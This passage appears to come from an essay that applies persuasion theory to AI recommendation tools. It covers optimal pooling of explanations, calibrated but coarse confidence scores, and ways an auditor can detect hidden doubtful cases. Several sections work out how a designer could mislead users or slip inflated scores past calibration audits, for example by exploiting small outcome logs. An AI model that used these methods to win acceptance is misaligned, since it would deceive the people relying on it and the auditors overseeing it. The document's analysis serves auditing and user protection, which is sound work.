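A doctor who has examined the patient differs from her colleagues in what she believes about this recommendation, as well as in how sure she needs to be. *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure* (Guo and Shmaya, 2019) studies a receiver of this kind. In its example, an online platform promotes a product whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a customer who buys gains the quality minus 0.75. If customers had no other information, half would buy under the platform's best policy, as in the evenly spread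 example above. But each customer also forms her own impression, which is favourable with a probability equal to the quality.

The platform's best policy is now to send one message for middling products and another for both very good and rather bad ones. Customers with either impression buy after the first message, but only those with a favourable impression buy after the second. In the numerical solution to the example, the first message covers qualities from about 0.66 to 0.88, and the second covers those from 0.45 to 0.66 and everything above 0.88. The platform sells to about 45 percent of customers.

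The platform groups its best products with the bad ones because customers differ in how likely they think top quality is. Guo and Shmaya write that the platform "lets its best products sell themselves". A customer with a favourable impression thinks top quality quite likely, so for her the top products make up for many bad ones, whereas a customer with an unfavourable impression thinks it unlikely, and the chance of getting it does little to persuade her.

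An AI adviser built this way would reserve its most persuasive explanations for middling cases and give the same vague explanation for its best and worst cases. Users' own evidence protects them a little. In the example, customers as a group get about an eighth of what they would gain from full disclosure, whereas customers with no impressions of their own would get none of it.

### When the designer doesn't know what users believe

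The calculations so far assume that the designer knows what users believe before they see an explanation. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025), the prosecutor is new to the job. The judge knows what share of defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor knows only that the court has been convicting 40 percent of them. If earlier prosecutors pushed for every conviction they could get, half of the convicted and none of the acquitted were guilty, so 20 percent of defendants are guilty. If earlier prosecutors tried to avoid convictions, all of the convicted and half of the acquitted were guilty, so 70 percent of defendants are guilty.

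To get the highest guaranteed conviction rate, the new prosecutor should assume that 20 percent of defendants are guilty. She then incriminates all the guilty and a quarter of the innocent, which guarantees a conviction rate of at least 40 percent. If 30 percent are actually guilty, as in the original courtroom example, she convicts 47.5 percent, compared with the 60 percent she could have convicted with full knowledge. Similarly, a designer of AI advice who knows only how often users accepted an earlier tool can match that tool's acceptance rate and may exceed it.

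This works because there are only two states. Rosenthal shows that with three or more states, as in the three-tier tool, no single belief is the worst case, and no policy is certain to do as well as whatever produced the past record. The designer then needs to know more about what users believe, though it would be enough to learn how common they think each kind of doubtful case is.

Users may also react too weakly to what they are told. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) models a person whose belief moves only a fixed fraction of the way from her prior to the correct posterior. If a user of the three-tier tool starts at 0.62 and moves 70 percent of the way, the correct posterior after a strong explanation must be 0.62 + 0.13 / 0.7 = 0.81 for her belief to reach 0.75. The designer then withholds the strong explanation from all the poor cases and a few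 of the borderline ones, and acceptance falls from 76.4 to 68 percent. She gains 0.038 per case from underreacting, whereas a perfectly rational user gains nothing. But if she moved less than about 39 percent of the way, she would refuse even clear cases.

A designer who doesn't know the fraction can learn it by trial. An explanation that is more reliable than necessary loses him a few acceptances, but one that is slightly too unreliable loses him all of them. Pan and colleagues' method therefore starts with very reliable explanations and makes them less reliable in small steps. When the user refuses, it goes back to the last level that worked and continues in much smaller steps. Over a million cases, repeatedly halving the range of possible values would take about 20 rounds, each of which might lose the user for a time, while this method takes about six. In the model, the user judges each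 explanation on its merits. If she saw what the designer was doing, she could refuse a few early recommendations on purpose to get more reliable explanations later.

### Explanations that must follow an order

Some of these policies would be hard to defend in public. Few people would accept a grading scheme that gave the best and worst students the same grade, but such a scheme can be optimal. *Explainable Information Design* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a school's students have averages spread evenly from 0 to 100. A top company hires students it believes average at least 80, and a lesser company hires those it believes average at least 40. The school gets a payoff of 1 for each student the top company hires and 0.9 for each the lesser company hires. Its best scheme gives an A to students above 77.5 or below 2.5, and a B to everyone else. The A students then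 average exactly 80 and the B students exactly 40, so everyone gets a job and the school's average payoff is 0.925 per student.

Chen and colleagues call a policy explainable if it cuts the scale into consecutive intervals and always gives every case in an interval the same message. This rules out random assignment and pools with a gap in the middle. They define the price of explainability as the designer's best payoff under this restriction divided by his best payoff without it, using the same number of messages. A value of 1 means the restriction does not reduce his payoff. They prove that the value is never below 1/2, though it can get arbitrarily close, and that it is never below 2/3 if the state is spread evenly. In the school example it is 0.995, because giving an A to everyone above 80 and a B to everyone else earns 0.92.

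The bound weakens when a case has several dimensions, such as how likely the recommendation is to be right and how much harm an error would do. If the messages must correspond to convex regions (regions without dents or gaps), the guarantee is 1/(m + 1) for m dimensions, which is one third for two dimensions.

A rule requiring ordered explanations gives users limited protection. When quality varies continuously and all users share one threshold, the acceptance-maximising policy is already ordered, so the rule changes nothing. The rule does affect the three-tier tool if the designer has to treat each tier as a whole. He then can't admit just a fifth of the poor cases, so he admits only the clear and borderline ones. Acceptance falls from 76.4 to 70 percent, and the user's gain rises from zero to 0.035.

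### Showing only true features

A different restriction limits explanations to facts about the case. The system might highlight three lines in a patient's record and leave the doctor to draw the conclusion. Guo and Spiess compare how such systems work for naive users, who take the highlighted features at face value, and for sophisticated ones.

Guo and Spiess's examples show that the explanations suited to sophisticated and naive users can differ greatly, even when designer and user want the same thing. Suppose one feature is either 0 or 1 and another is either 0 or 9, with all four combinations equally likely, and the system may show only one feature. It could show the first when their sum is odd and the second when their sum is even. A user who knows this rule can work out both values. A naive user fills in the missing value with its average, so her expected squared error is 10.25, compared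 with 0.25 if the system always showed the second feature. Guo and Spiess call this kind of loss the price of complexity. They call the loss from giving a sophisticated user a policy designed for a naive one the price of simplicity. Both can be arbitrarily large.

They recommend designing for the naive user, partly because computing the best policy for a sophisticated user is intractable in general. They tested simple methods on survey data for about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, with a simulated user who filled in what she wasn't shown. Choosing ten features separately for each home cut her error by more than half compared with showing the same ten for every home. It also worked better than showing all 43 features other than the price, because some true facts would have misled her.

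A designer who wants users to accept recommendations can exploit the same gap. For example, a recommendation might depend on three factors, each equally likely to count for or against it. Its chance of being right is 0.2, plus 0.25 for each factor in favour. The system can show the user only one factor, and the user accepts if they put the chance at 0.7 or higher.

If the designer shows a favourable factor whenever there is one, he can do so in seven cases out of eight. A naive user assumes that one of the other two factors is probably favourable as well, puts the chance that the recommendation is right at 0.7, and accepts. But these recommendations are right only 63 percent of the time, and she loses about 0.06 per case. A sophisticated user knows that the designer shows a favourable factor whenever he can, so she rejects all these recommendations. To persuade her, he has to show an unfavourable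 factor in most of the cases that have only one favourable factor. She then accepts in 62.5 percent of cases, compared with 87.5 percent for the naive user and 50 percent for a user who sees all three factors.

Requiring explanations to cite only true features stops the designer from making a case with nothing in its favour look good. But it doesn't restore the obedience constraint for naive users, who don't allow for the designer's selection of which features to show.

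### Hiding the AI's reasons

Pooling has so far left users no better off than full disclosure, and usually worse off. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers the best argument that pooling can help users, or at least the organisation they work for. It examines what happens when an AI system disagrees with a professional and either explains why or doesn't.

In their model, a doctor has to decide whether a condition is present. There are two features, each positive or negative. One is critical and matches the truth exactly, the other is noise, and nobody knows for certain which is which. The doctor looks at both features and may miss a positive one, but she never sees one that isn't there. She also forms a view about which feature is critical. The AI does the same independently, with its own error rates. Given the model's assumptions about how common positive features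 are, each diagnoses the condition only after detecting a positive in the feature it takes to be critical.

Now suppose the doctor says no and the AI says yes. There are two possible reasons.

- In an attention difference, the AI has seen a positive in the very feature that the doctor considers critical. She overlooked it. If the AI shows her, she always changes her mind.
- In a comprehension difference, the AI has found nothing there either, and bases its answer on the feature that she considers noise. If the AI shows her this, she changes her mind only if her own judgment about which feature matters is poor enough.

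If the AI gives only its recommendation, she has to weigh the two possibilities. Li and colleagues plot one example with specific error rates, and their formulas allow a worked case. Take a doctor who picks the critical feature correctly 82 percent of the time and who has seen a positive only in the feature she considers noise. If she learned that the disagreement was about comprehension, she would put the probability of the condition at 46 percent and stick to her no. If she learned that she had missed something, she would be certain of the condition, since both features would be positive. Without reasons, she thinks it 14.5 percent likely that she missed something, which gives

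0.145 × 1 + 0.855 × 0.456 = 0.535

That is above one half, so she says yes. Li and colleagues call this the averaging effect, which is another name for pooling. The disagreements about missed evidence are the clear cases, and their slack leads her to accept the AI's advice in disagreements about judgment too. With these error rates, an AI that shows its reasons persuades doctors in a comprehension difference only if they pick the right feature at most 79 percent of the time. Without reasons, the limit is 85 percent. The gap between the limits widens for less attentive doctors, who have more cause to suspect that they missed something.

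So far, this makes the AI more persuasive and the doctor less accurate, because she has less information and wants only to be right. She can be worse off even when she and the AI both answer no, because the AI may have detected a positive finding in a feature that she considers critical but it treats as noise. If the AI had shown her this finding, a doctor with good judgment would have corrected her answer.

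The conclusion changes when the doctor cares about her reputation. Li and colleagues cite research in which people rated physicians who used computerised aids as less capable. In their extended model, some doctors are experts who always know which feature is critical, and the rest identify it less reliably than the AI. An evaluator sees each doctor's first and final decisions and whatever the AI reveals. The doctors care only about looking like experts.

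When the AI shows its reasons in a comprehension difference, an expert rightly stands by her disagreement with its advice. A weaker doctor should accept the advice, but doing so would reveal her lower ability, so she copies the expert and rejects it. When the AI hides its reasons, even an expert accepts the advice, since she may have missed something. Accepting therefore carries no stigma, so the weaker doctor can accept too. The evaluator isn't fooled, but he learns nothing about the doctor's ability in either situation.

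Li and colleagues prove that hiding the reasons raises average accuracy if experts are rare enough. Their proof uses a deliberately crude bound, and the result can hold even when experts are much more common than the bound allows. In one example, the condition is present in 45 percent of cases and the noise feature is positive in 25 percent. Doctors notice 80 percent of positives, and the AI detects 90 percent. The AI picks the critical feature correctly 90 percent of the time, and weaker doctors do so 80 percent of the time. Hiding the reasons then raises the weaker doctors' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points and lowers the experts' by 1.8, so the average improves unless more than about 70 percent of the doctors are experts.

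The argument needs several assumptions:

- People's mistakes of attention must be mainly oversights. If doctors and the AI never missed a positive but sometimes saw one that wasn't there, hiding the reasons would make the AI's yes less persuasive.
- The AI must be the one saying yes. When the doctor says yes and the AI says no, hiding the reasons makes it less persuasive.
- The AI must be very good, because even experts have to give way to an unexplained recommendation. With the error rates from the 82 percent example, it would have to pick the critical feature correctly at least 94 percent of the time, and there it managed only 77.5. (If the experts were slightly fallible, the requirement would be lower.)
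- Reputation must weigh heavily, and weaker doctors must be able to copy experts. Audits or documentation that let experts prove themselves can remove the benefit.

The model also has no designer who profits from acceptance. Its AI gives a yes only when it rates the condition as more likely than not, and the mix of disagreements depends on how doctors and the AI make mistakes. In the worked case, the doctor's belief is 0.535, slightly above one half. A vendor paid for each accepted recommendation could exploit that margin by having the AI give a yes in weaker cases too, and the doctor couldn't tell because she doesn't see the reasons. A hospital that wants these benefits therefore has to control when the AI recommends something as well as how much it explains.

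A better option may be to let doctors consult the AI in private, so that the evaluator sees only their final decision. Li and colleagues show that this can also improve accuracy. The weaker doctor can then take good advice without revealing that she is weaker, and the AI can still show her its findings.

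## Theory: why calibrated confidence scores can still hide doubtful cases

Many AI tools attach a probability to each recommendation. Requiring these probabilities to be calibrated is an obvious safeguard, but a designer can meet that requirement and still give doubtful and clear cases the same score. A score of 75 percent is calibrated if recommendations that carry it are right 75 percent of the time. Anyone with a log of past scores and outcomes can check this without knowing how the tool works.

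Feng and Tang show how calibrated scores can hide doubtful cases, using two equally common kinds of case with a 0.3 and a 0.9 chance of a good outcome. A predictor that outputs the true chance for each case is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always outputs 0.6, the average of the two chances. A user who accepts recommendations scored 0.6 or above accepts half of them from the first predictor and all of them from the second.

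The designer of the three-tier tool can do the same by replacing his strong explanation with "75 percent" and his weak one with "20 percent". Both scores are exactly accurate, but the user can't tell from the higher one whether a recommendation is clear, borderline or poor.

### Spending an error budget

No real predictor is perfectly calibrated, so an audit has to tolerate some error. The usual measure is expected calibration error. For each score, the auditor takes the gap between the stated probability and the share of cases that turned out well, then averages the gaps, weighting each by how often the score appears:

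ECE = E[ |p − κ(p)| ],

where p is the stated probability and κ(p) is the true success rate among cases given that score. If a predictor states 0.4 and 0.7 for the two kinds of case above, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, and the error is 0.15.

Feng and Tang ask how a designer would use a fixed allowance of such error. In their model, the user takes each score at face value as long as the predictor stays within the allowance. Suppose the allowance for the three-tier tool is 0.02. The designer can then add more poor cases to the pool and still label it 75 percent, even though its true quality falls below that. Each extra poor case falls short of the label by 0.55, so the designer can add 0.02 / 0.55, or 3.6 percent of all cases. This raises acceptance from 76.4 to 80 percent. Recommendations in the pool are now right 72.5 percent of the time, which is 0.025 below the label. Since the pool holds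 80 percent of cases, the error is 0.025 × 0.8, or 0.02.

| Error budget | Acceptance | True quality of the "75 percent" pool | Wrong recommendations accepted, per 1,000 cases | User's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.4% | 0.75 | 191 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 80% | 0.725 | 220 | −0.02 |
| 0.05 | 85.5% | 0.69 | 264 | −0.05 |
| 0.13 | 100% | 0.62 | 380 | −0.13 |

A user who knew the policy would refuse the pool in the second row, but this user accepts it because she knows only the score. Her average loss equals the error budget, so in this example the budget limits how much inflated scores can harm her.

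A designer may have some room to inflate confidence scores even if the auditor's official tolerance is zero. Telling a true rate of 72.5 percent from a claimed 75 percent, with a margin of two standard errors, takes about 1,200 cases with known outcomes. If a hospital's log contains only 300 such cases, the designer can inflate the score by 2.5 percentage points with little risk of being caught.

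Feng and Tang's main theorem describes the best predictor when the designer's payoff depends only on what the user does. At least one best predictor overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and is calibrated in between, though either kind of error may be absent. This pattern arises because the designer can always pull scores towards the average by pooling cases, which adds no calibration error. He therefore needs his permitted calibration error only to push scores further from the average than honest pooling can.

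In the three-tier example, the designer overstates only the top score because he gains nothing from a lower one. He would distort scores at both ends if, for example, a hospital paid him for each case that no specialist had to review, and specialists reviewed every case scored above 0.1 and below 0.9. If the true chances were 0.15 and 0.85, he would state 0.1 and 0.9, an error of 0.05, and no case would be reviewed. The theorem also implies that each unit of error must raise his payoff by the same amount wherever he uses it, since otherwise he would move it to where it raised his payoff more.

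Neural networks often show this pattern too, with overconfidence at high probabilities and underconfidence at low ones. Feng and Tang suggest that their theorem may help explain it, with the training loss function taking the place of the designer's payoff, though they acknowledge that their simplified payoff may not capture every loss function. Inflated scores at the high end give an auditor only weak evidence that a designer was trying to win acceptance, because ordinary training can also produce them.

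### When a larger budget helps the user

One might expect the user always to prefer a smaller error budget. Feng and Tang construct an example in which she doesn't. A quarter of cases have a success chance of about 0.1, half have 0.85, and a quarter are certain to succeed. The user has four options:

- one that she takes only if success is almost impossible, for which the designer earns 5;
- a safe one, for which he earns nothing;
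- one worth taking from a probability of 0.9, for which he earns 1;
- one that pays her very well but is worth taking only if success is certain, for which he earns 2.

With no budget, the designer pools the certain cases with the 0.85 cases. Their average is exactly 0.9, so the user takes the third option in all of them and gains nothing overall. The designer uses the first 0.025 of budget to describe the 0.1 cases as almost hopeless, which earns him 5 each time and lowers the user's average payoff to about −0.25.

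With the next 0.025 of the budget, he overstates the 0.85 cases as 0.9, so he no longer needs the certain cases to raise their average and can tell the user when success is certain. She then takes the fourth option, which he also prefers to the third. At a budget of 0.05, her average payoff is about 2.2. Beyond that, he starts calling the 0.85 cases certain too, and her losses are unlimited because, in this example, a mistake with the fourth option brings an infinite loss.

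The designer can now make doubtful cases acceptable with a false score instead of grouping them with clear ones, so the clear cases can be disclosed. For the user to benefit, she must have an option that is worth taking only when she is certain, and the designer must want her to take it. A user who can only accept or refuse has no such option, which is why every increase in the budget hurts her in the three-tier example.

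### Calibration in place of commitment

In the courtroom model, the judge has to know the sender's policy, trust it and apply Bayes' rule, which few users of an AI tool could do. Feng and Tang argue that calibration is a weaker and more practical form of commitment. The designer can produce scores by any method, provided the calibration error stays within the budget. The user can act on each score without knowing the overall mix of cases or the policy behind the scores.

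A user who follows perfectly calibrated scores can't, on average, end up worse off than she would be without the tool, whereas a user who is mistaken about the designer's policy can. But calibration doesn't stop the designer from pooling doubtful cases with clear ones. Even at zero calibration error, the predictor that serves him best pools the same cases he would pool in ordinary Bayesian persuasion. Calibration can even make pooling more useful to the designer, because it gives users a reason to believe the score that the pooled cases share.

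Someone has to enforce the guarantee, and in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) the user does. She tests an expert's forecasts for calibration in every period. If they pass, she takes them at face value. If they fail, she falls back on a default action, which penalizes the expert. The expert still has reason to choose strategically among forecasts that would pass.

In *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025) require less than full calibration. They assume that real cases have too many features for either side to learn the full distribution of case types from past data. A predictor is decision-calibrated if its scores are right on average across all the cases that lead a user to take the same action. If a user can accept or refuse recommendations, the average score of those she accepts must match their success rate, and the same must hold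 for those she refuses. Individual scores within each group may still be wrong.

This is enough to guarantee that she has no "swap regret", meaning she couldn't have done better by switching every acceptance to a refusal, or every refusal to an acceptance. The pool at 0.75 meets this test because refusing all of it would leave her just as well off. She would do better by refusing only the borderline and poor cases in it, but the guarantee doesn't cover changes that require information the score leaves out. Tang and colleagues also show that any approximately decision-calibrated predictor can be converted into an approximately calibrated one that leads to the same actions. The weaker standard therefore allows the designer at least as much pooling as the stronger one.

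Tang and colleagues' algorithm finds a nearly optimal predictor of this kind from a limited sample of past cases. With one user, the designer does about as well as if he knew the full distribution and chose from the same class of predictors. They have benevolent uses in mind, such as forecasts of stress on the electricity grid that encourage people to save power. But the method doesn't require a benevolent aim. A commercial designer could use it to pool cases without first working out how common each kind is.

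### Making false scores costly

Penalties for false scores can also produce calibration without a fixed budget. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) models a platform that promotes products to customers who see its forecasts but not its algorithm. The platform incurs a penalty, such as a loss of reputation, proportional to the average distance between its claims and the truth. If the penalty is zero, nobody buys, because the platform would attach its most persuasive claim to everything. If the penalty is high enough, the platform can earn about as much as it would with full commitment.

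Suppose the payoff for the three-tier tool's designer is his acceptance rate minus λ times the calibration error, and the user no longer takes scores on trust. Adding one more poor case to the 75 percent pool gains him at most one acceptance and reduces his payoff by 0.55λ through the calibration error. If λ is at least 1.82, he has no reason to add it, and the user can safely accept the whole pool. If λ is only 1, the user has to remove his incentive by accepting just 55 percent of the recommendations scored at 75 percent. (She is indifferent at that score, so refusing some doesn't make her worse off.) Overall acceptance then falls from 76.4 percent to 42 percent.

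Raising the penalty from 1 to 1.82 would therefore nearly double acceptance, while the user's average gain would stay at zero. Guo and Shmaya prove that a higher penalty never lowers the platform's payoff in its best equilibrium, at least in promotion games with suitable distance measures, so a designer might welcome strict rules against false scores. The rules do protect users who take scores at face value, since they are the ones harmed by inflated scores.

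A weak penalty can also change which products the platform recommends. In one of Guo and Shmaya's examples, an eighth of products are worth −2 to the customer, half are worth −1, and the rest 1. With full commitment, the platform would recommend all the good products and three quarters of the −1 products. When the penalty is low, it recommends all the good products, all the −2 products and only a quarter of the −1 products.

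The platform does this to make its claim more believable. It states the full mix of products it recommends, and only a fifth of them are −1 products. Every product it doesn't recommend is a −1 product, so secretly recommending more of them would distort the stated mix more than under the commitment policy, and the penalty would be larger. Guo and Shmaya make a related point about extreme claims, using Airbnb's "superhosts" as an example. Superhosts are supposed to cancel less than 1 percent of bookings, so two recent cancellations are enough to make customers suspicious.

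Guo and Shmaya also checked a real label. The property site Redfin defined a "hot home" as one with at least a 70 percent chance of having an accepted offer within two weeks of its debut. They followed 2,150 homes in Cook County, Illinois, that Redfin had labelled hot during two weeks in March 2018, and 53.1 percent had an accepted offer in that time. The sample covers only one county in one season, but it is large enough that chance can hardly explain the shortfall from 70 percent.

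It is less clear that the label misled anyone. If small exaggerations carry almost no penalty and only large ones carry a heavy one, the platform in Guo and Shmaya's model exaggerates in its best equilibrium, and customers know this and discount the claim. In Feng and Tang's model, customers would take the 70 percent at face value and be worse off for it. The Redfin data can't show which of these happened, because they record what happened to the homes but not what buyers believed.

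### What an auditor should measure

An auditor looking for pooling needs to know how well the scores separate good cases from bad ones, a property called resolution. For calibrated scores, it can be measured as the variance of the stated probabilities. In the three-tier example, full disclosure gives

0.4 × (0.95 − 0.62)² + 0.3 × (0.60 − 0.62)² + 0.3 × (0.20 − 0.62)² = 0.097,

and the designer's best policy gives

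0.764 × (0.75 − 0.62)² + 0.236 × (0.20 − 0.62)² = 0.055.

The missing 0.042 is the variance of case quality inside the pool. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) call this quantity grouping loss in *Beyond calibration*. In their example, a calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, but some may belong to a subgroup in which everyone has cancer and others to one in which only 20 percent do.

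Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a standard result that splits a predictor's total error into a calibration loss, a grouping loss and an irreducible loss due to chance. Measured by the Brier score (the average squared gap between score and outcome), the three-tier tool's error under full disclosure is 0.139, all of it irreducible. Under pooling the error is 0.181, with a calibration loss of zero and a grouping loss of 0.042. An auditor who saw only the total couldn't tell whether the designer was pooling or the cases were hard to predict. Low resolution is ambiguous in the same way.

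The most direct solution is to obtain the system's internal scores, which are the probabilities it computes before the designer decides what to display. The auditor checks that these scores are calibrated and compares their resolution with that of the displayed scores. A drop in resolution from 0.097 to 0.055 shows that the display omits information the system had.

Even this comparison can mislead if it covers all cases together. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, so that the pool contains the clear cases and a few borderline ones, and the user refuses everything else. Resolution is 0.069 if the designer gives all refused cases one score, but scoring the refused borderline and poor cases separately raises it to 0.090, close to the maximum of 0.097. The user accepts the same cases either way and still gains nothing. A designer required to reach a minimum resolution could therefore do so by adding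 detail about recommendations the user would refuse anyway.

A measure based on decisions avoids this problem. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) define the informativeness gap between two predictors as the most anyone could gain by using the first instead of the second, over all decisions with stakes of a standard size. In their example, it rains half the time, so a forecaster who always says 50 percent is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster slightly misstates the chance on a few days but gives a correct 0 or 100 percent on nearly all the others. The second forecaster is less well calibrated but at least as useful for every decision.

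For calibrated predictors, the gap has a simple formula. At each threshold t, the auditor averages the amount by which scores fall below t, counting scores above t as zero, and subtracts the second predictor's average from the first's. The gap is twice the largest difference. Comparing full disclosure with the designer's pool gives differences of about 0.026 at a threshold of 0.6, 0.08 at 0.75 and 0.02 at 0.9. For a user who accepts or refuses, these are exactly the amounts that pooling costs her. The loss is largest at 0.75, the threshold for which the designer built the pool. (The gap itself is 0.16, because the definition also allows decisions in which refusing has stakes of its own.)

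### Breaking outcomes down by case features

A company may refuse to share its internal scores, or may train a cruder model so that it has no finer scores to share. An auditor can then use features of the cases instead. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take the cases that share a score, group them by their features and compare the groups' success rates. Any spread beyond chance shows that the score covers cases of different quality. This spread gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, since quality may also vary within each group.

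Suppose the auditor of the three-tier tool finds a feature that picks out the clear cases but doesn't separate borderline cases from poor ones. Among the recommendations scored at 75 percent, those with the feature are right 95 percent of the time and the rest 53 percent. This reveals 0.034 of the 0.042 that pooling hides. The auditor must not group scores too coarsely, because lumping 0.7 and 0.8 together creates variation that the tool didn't hide. Perez-Lebel and colleagues correct for this in their estimate.

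Researchers have found grouping loss in ordinary vision and language models, particularly when the data differed from the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same approach to large language models and the confidence scores attached to their answers. So a model can treat different cases alike only because it failed to learn the difference. A breakdown by features shows that a score is too coarse, but showing that someone made it coarse on purpose requires internal scores or design documents.

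Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires scores to be calibrated within every subgroup that an efficient procedure can identify, as well as overall. In practice, an auditor chooses the subgroups, and that choice affects whether the check reveals the mix of clear and doubtful cases in the pool. If the groups are defined by age and sex, and each has the same mix of clear, borderline and poor cases, the 75 percent score is accurate in every group and the pool passes.

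A single well-chosen group can be enough to break up the pool. If the auditor can identify the clear cases, the designer has to score them at 0.95. The remaining cases average 0.4, and no pool made from them can reach 0.75. Acceptance therefore falls to 40 percent, and the user gains the full 0.08. If the auditor can identify only the poor cases, the designer has to score those at 0.2 but can still pool clear and borderline cases at 0.8. Acceptance is then 70 percent, and the user gains 0.035.

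The system's own internal score would define the ideal groups, because it separates cases exactly as finely as the designer could. Without it, the auditor has to guess which features the system relies on. Feng and Tang leave open which predictor is best under multicalibration. They note that users would then respond to a score differently depending on the case's group, so multicalibration might also require telling users the group.

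## Theory: what the designer must be able to commit to

The designer of the three-tier tool gets 76.4 percent of recommendations accepted only because he withholds the strong explanation from most poor cases. But when he faces a poor case, he would rather show the strong explanation, because the user is certain to refuse a weak one and might accept a strong one. If nothing stops him, he will show the strong explanation in every case. The average quality of the cases that carry it then falls to the overall average of 0.62, below the user's threshold of 0.75, and she stops accepting any recommendations.

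Changing the wording doesn't help, because if a message won acceptances, the designer would attach it to every case. Economists call communication cheap talk when the sender can say anything after seeing the case. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, reviews how a rational person can be persuaded by someone she knows is trying to persuade her. He starts with a proof that this can't happen if the sender always wants more of the same action and can send any message without penalty.

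The designer bears the whole loss from this collapse, because the user gained nothing from his acceptance-maximising policy and gains nothing once she stops listening. A designer with wary users therefore has a reason to commit to a policy, but the reason weakens as more users are naive. Suppose naive users accept any recommendation that has a strong explanation. If the designer does not commit, he shows a strong explanation every time, and naive users accept every recommendation while wary users accept none. If he commits, both groups accept 76.4 percent. He therefore prefers not to commit if more than 76.4 percent of his users are naive.

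Shared interests can replace commitment, and Little lists them among the standard explanations for persuasion. In the earlier liability example, a designer who earns 1 per acceptance stops wanting poor cases accepted once each error costs him more than 1.25. If errors cost him 1.3, he gives the strong explanation only to clear and borderline cases even when he is free to do otherwise, so users can accept the cases that carry it. He then earns about 0.52 per case, but would earn nothing if he had neither liability nor a way to commit, so a designer whom nobody trusts can profit from a high enough penalty for errors.

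### Explanations that can be checked

Cheap talk fails because any explanation can go with any case. Suppose instead that the designer can prove a case's quality or stay silent, but cannot fake a proof. He proves that clear cases are clear, and users accept them. A user who sees no proof concludes that the case is borderline or poor. The AI is right in 40 percent of those cases, so she refuses. Users accept 40 percent of all cases, the same as under full disclosure, even though disclosure is voluntary.

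The designer discloses more if the user relies on the tool in proportion to its expected quality. If she takes silence to mean a quality of 0.40, the designer gains by proving that a borderline case has a quality of 0.60. Then only poor cases are left without proof, so she takes silence to mean 0.20. Economists call this unravelling. As Little explains, people may reveal mediocre or even somewhat unfavourable information because keeping quiet would look worse.

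Unravelling can stop early if a true statement is allowed to be vague. The designer could describe both clear and borderline cases as "at least 60 percent likely to be right". Their average quality is 0.80, so a user who expects this policy accepts them all. The designer has no reason to be more precise about the clear cases, which the user already accepts, and he can't truthfully make the statement about a poor case. He therefore gets 70 percent acceptance without committing to a policy. But this depends on how users read vague statements. If they assume that "at least 60 percent" means exactly 60, they refuse, and the designer has to prove each clear case separately.

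Whether the designer needs commitment therefore depends largely on what the explanation contains. A doctor can look up a laboratory value or a quoted line from the patient's record, but not whether "strong evidence" was the right label for this case or whether a summary of the system's reasoning is faithful. The designer needs some form of commitment for explanations that rely on claims she can't look up.

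### What full commitment includes

The calculation that gave 76.4 percent assumed four things about the designer and his users:

- **A fixed rule.** The designer decides which explanation goes with which kind of case before he sees the cases, and he doesn't change the rule afterwards. For software, this covers the model, the instructions it runs on, the cutoffs between labels and the template that turns its output into text. Freezing the model alone leaves him free to change the rest.
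- **One explanation per case.** He doesn't generate several explanations and show the most persuasive one.
- **Informed users.** Users know the rule and the mix of cases. If the share of clear cases drops from 40 to 35 percent and the share of poor ones rises to match, the quality of the pool falls from 0.75 to 0.73, even though the rule is the same. Users who knew this would stop accepting.
- **Acceptance at the threshold.** A user who is exactly indifferent accepts.

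The tie in the last assumption is usually easy to break, as it was in the courtroom. If the designer includes slightly fewer poor cases, raising the pool's quality to 0.76, the user strictly prefers to accept, and acceptance is still 75 percent.

*Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) examines when this remedy works. It changes the courtroom example so that the judge can impose either life imprisonment or death, which she considers equivalent. The prosecutor, however, would rather see an acquittal than an execution. The prior probability of guilt is 0.25. If the judge chooses life whenever she is indifferent, the prosecutor's usual investigation sends half of the defendants to prison for life. If she chooses death instead, half are sentenced to death, his worst outcome, so he prefers not to investigate. Stronger evidence doesn't help him, because the judge is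 indifferent between the two sentences however sure she is of guilt.

A shopping assistant could have this problem if the customers it persuades to buy a product are just as happy to buy it from a rival. But the tie has to be exact, so the problem disappears if the rival charges slightly more. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and actions, for almost all preferences the receiver could have, every equilibrium gives the sender the same payoff. They also show that this usually remains true when commitment is slightly imperfect. So the assumption about ties matters little, and the main difficulty is with the other three assumptions.

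### A policy that holds most of the time

Real commitments are often partial. A company may follow its published rule on most days and override it when sales are poor. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, model a sender who announces a reporting rule that holds only with some probability, which they call credibility. The rest of the time, the sender sees the state and chooses the message himself. The receiver sees the message but can't tell whether it came from the rule or from the sender. Credibility of 1 gives the courtroom model, and credibility of 0 gives cheap talk.

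If the three-tier tool has a credibility of 0.9, one case in ten gets the strong explanation whatever its quality, so the pool contains at least a tenth of each tier. The designer can still get his best pool, which contains all the clear and borderline cases and 21 percent of the poor ones. He announces a stricter rule, under which only 12 percent of poor cases get the strong explanation, and his lapses bring the total up to 21 percent. If he announced the original rule and then broke it one time in ten, the pool's quality would be 0.73, and informed users would refuse.

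| Credibility | Cases that get the strong explanation under the announced rule | Acceptance, including lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear, borderline and 21% of poor | 76.4% |
| 0.9 | Clear, borderline and 12% of poor | 76.4% |
| 0.79 | Clear and borderline | 76.4% |
| 0.7 | Clear and 54% of borderline | 69.3% |
| 0.62 | Clear only | 63% |
| Below 0.62 | Any rule | 0% |

Down to a credibility of about 0.79, the designer loses nothing. Below that, his lapses alone put more poor cases in the pool than he would choose, and he has to make up for them by announcing a rule that excludes some borderline cases. At about 0.62, the announced rule is full disclosure, which is as strict as a rule can be. The lapses put 38 percent of the borderline and poor cases in the pool, which uses up all the slack:

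0.38 × (0.045 + 0.165) = 0.08

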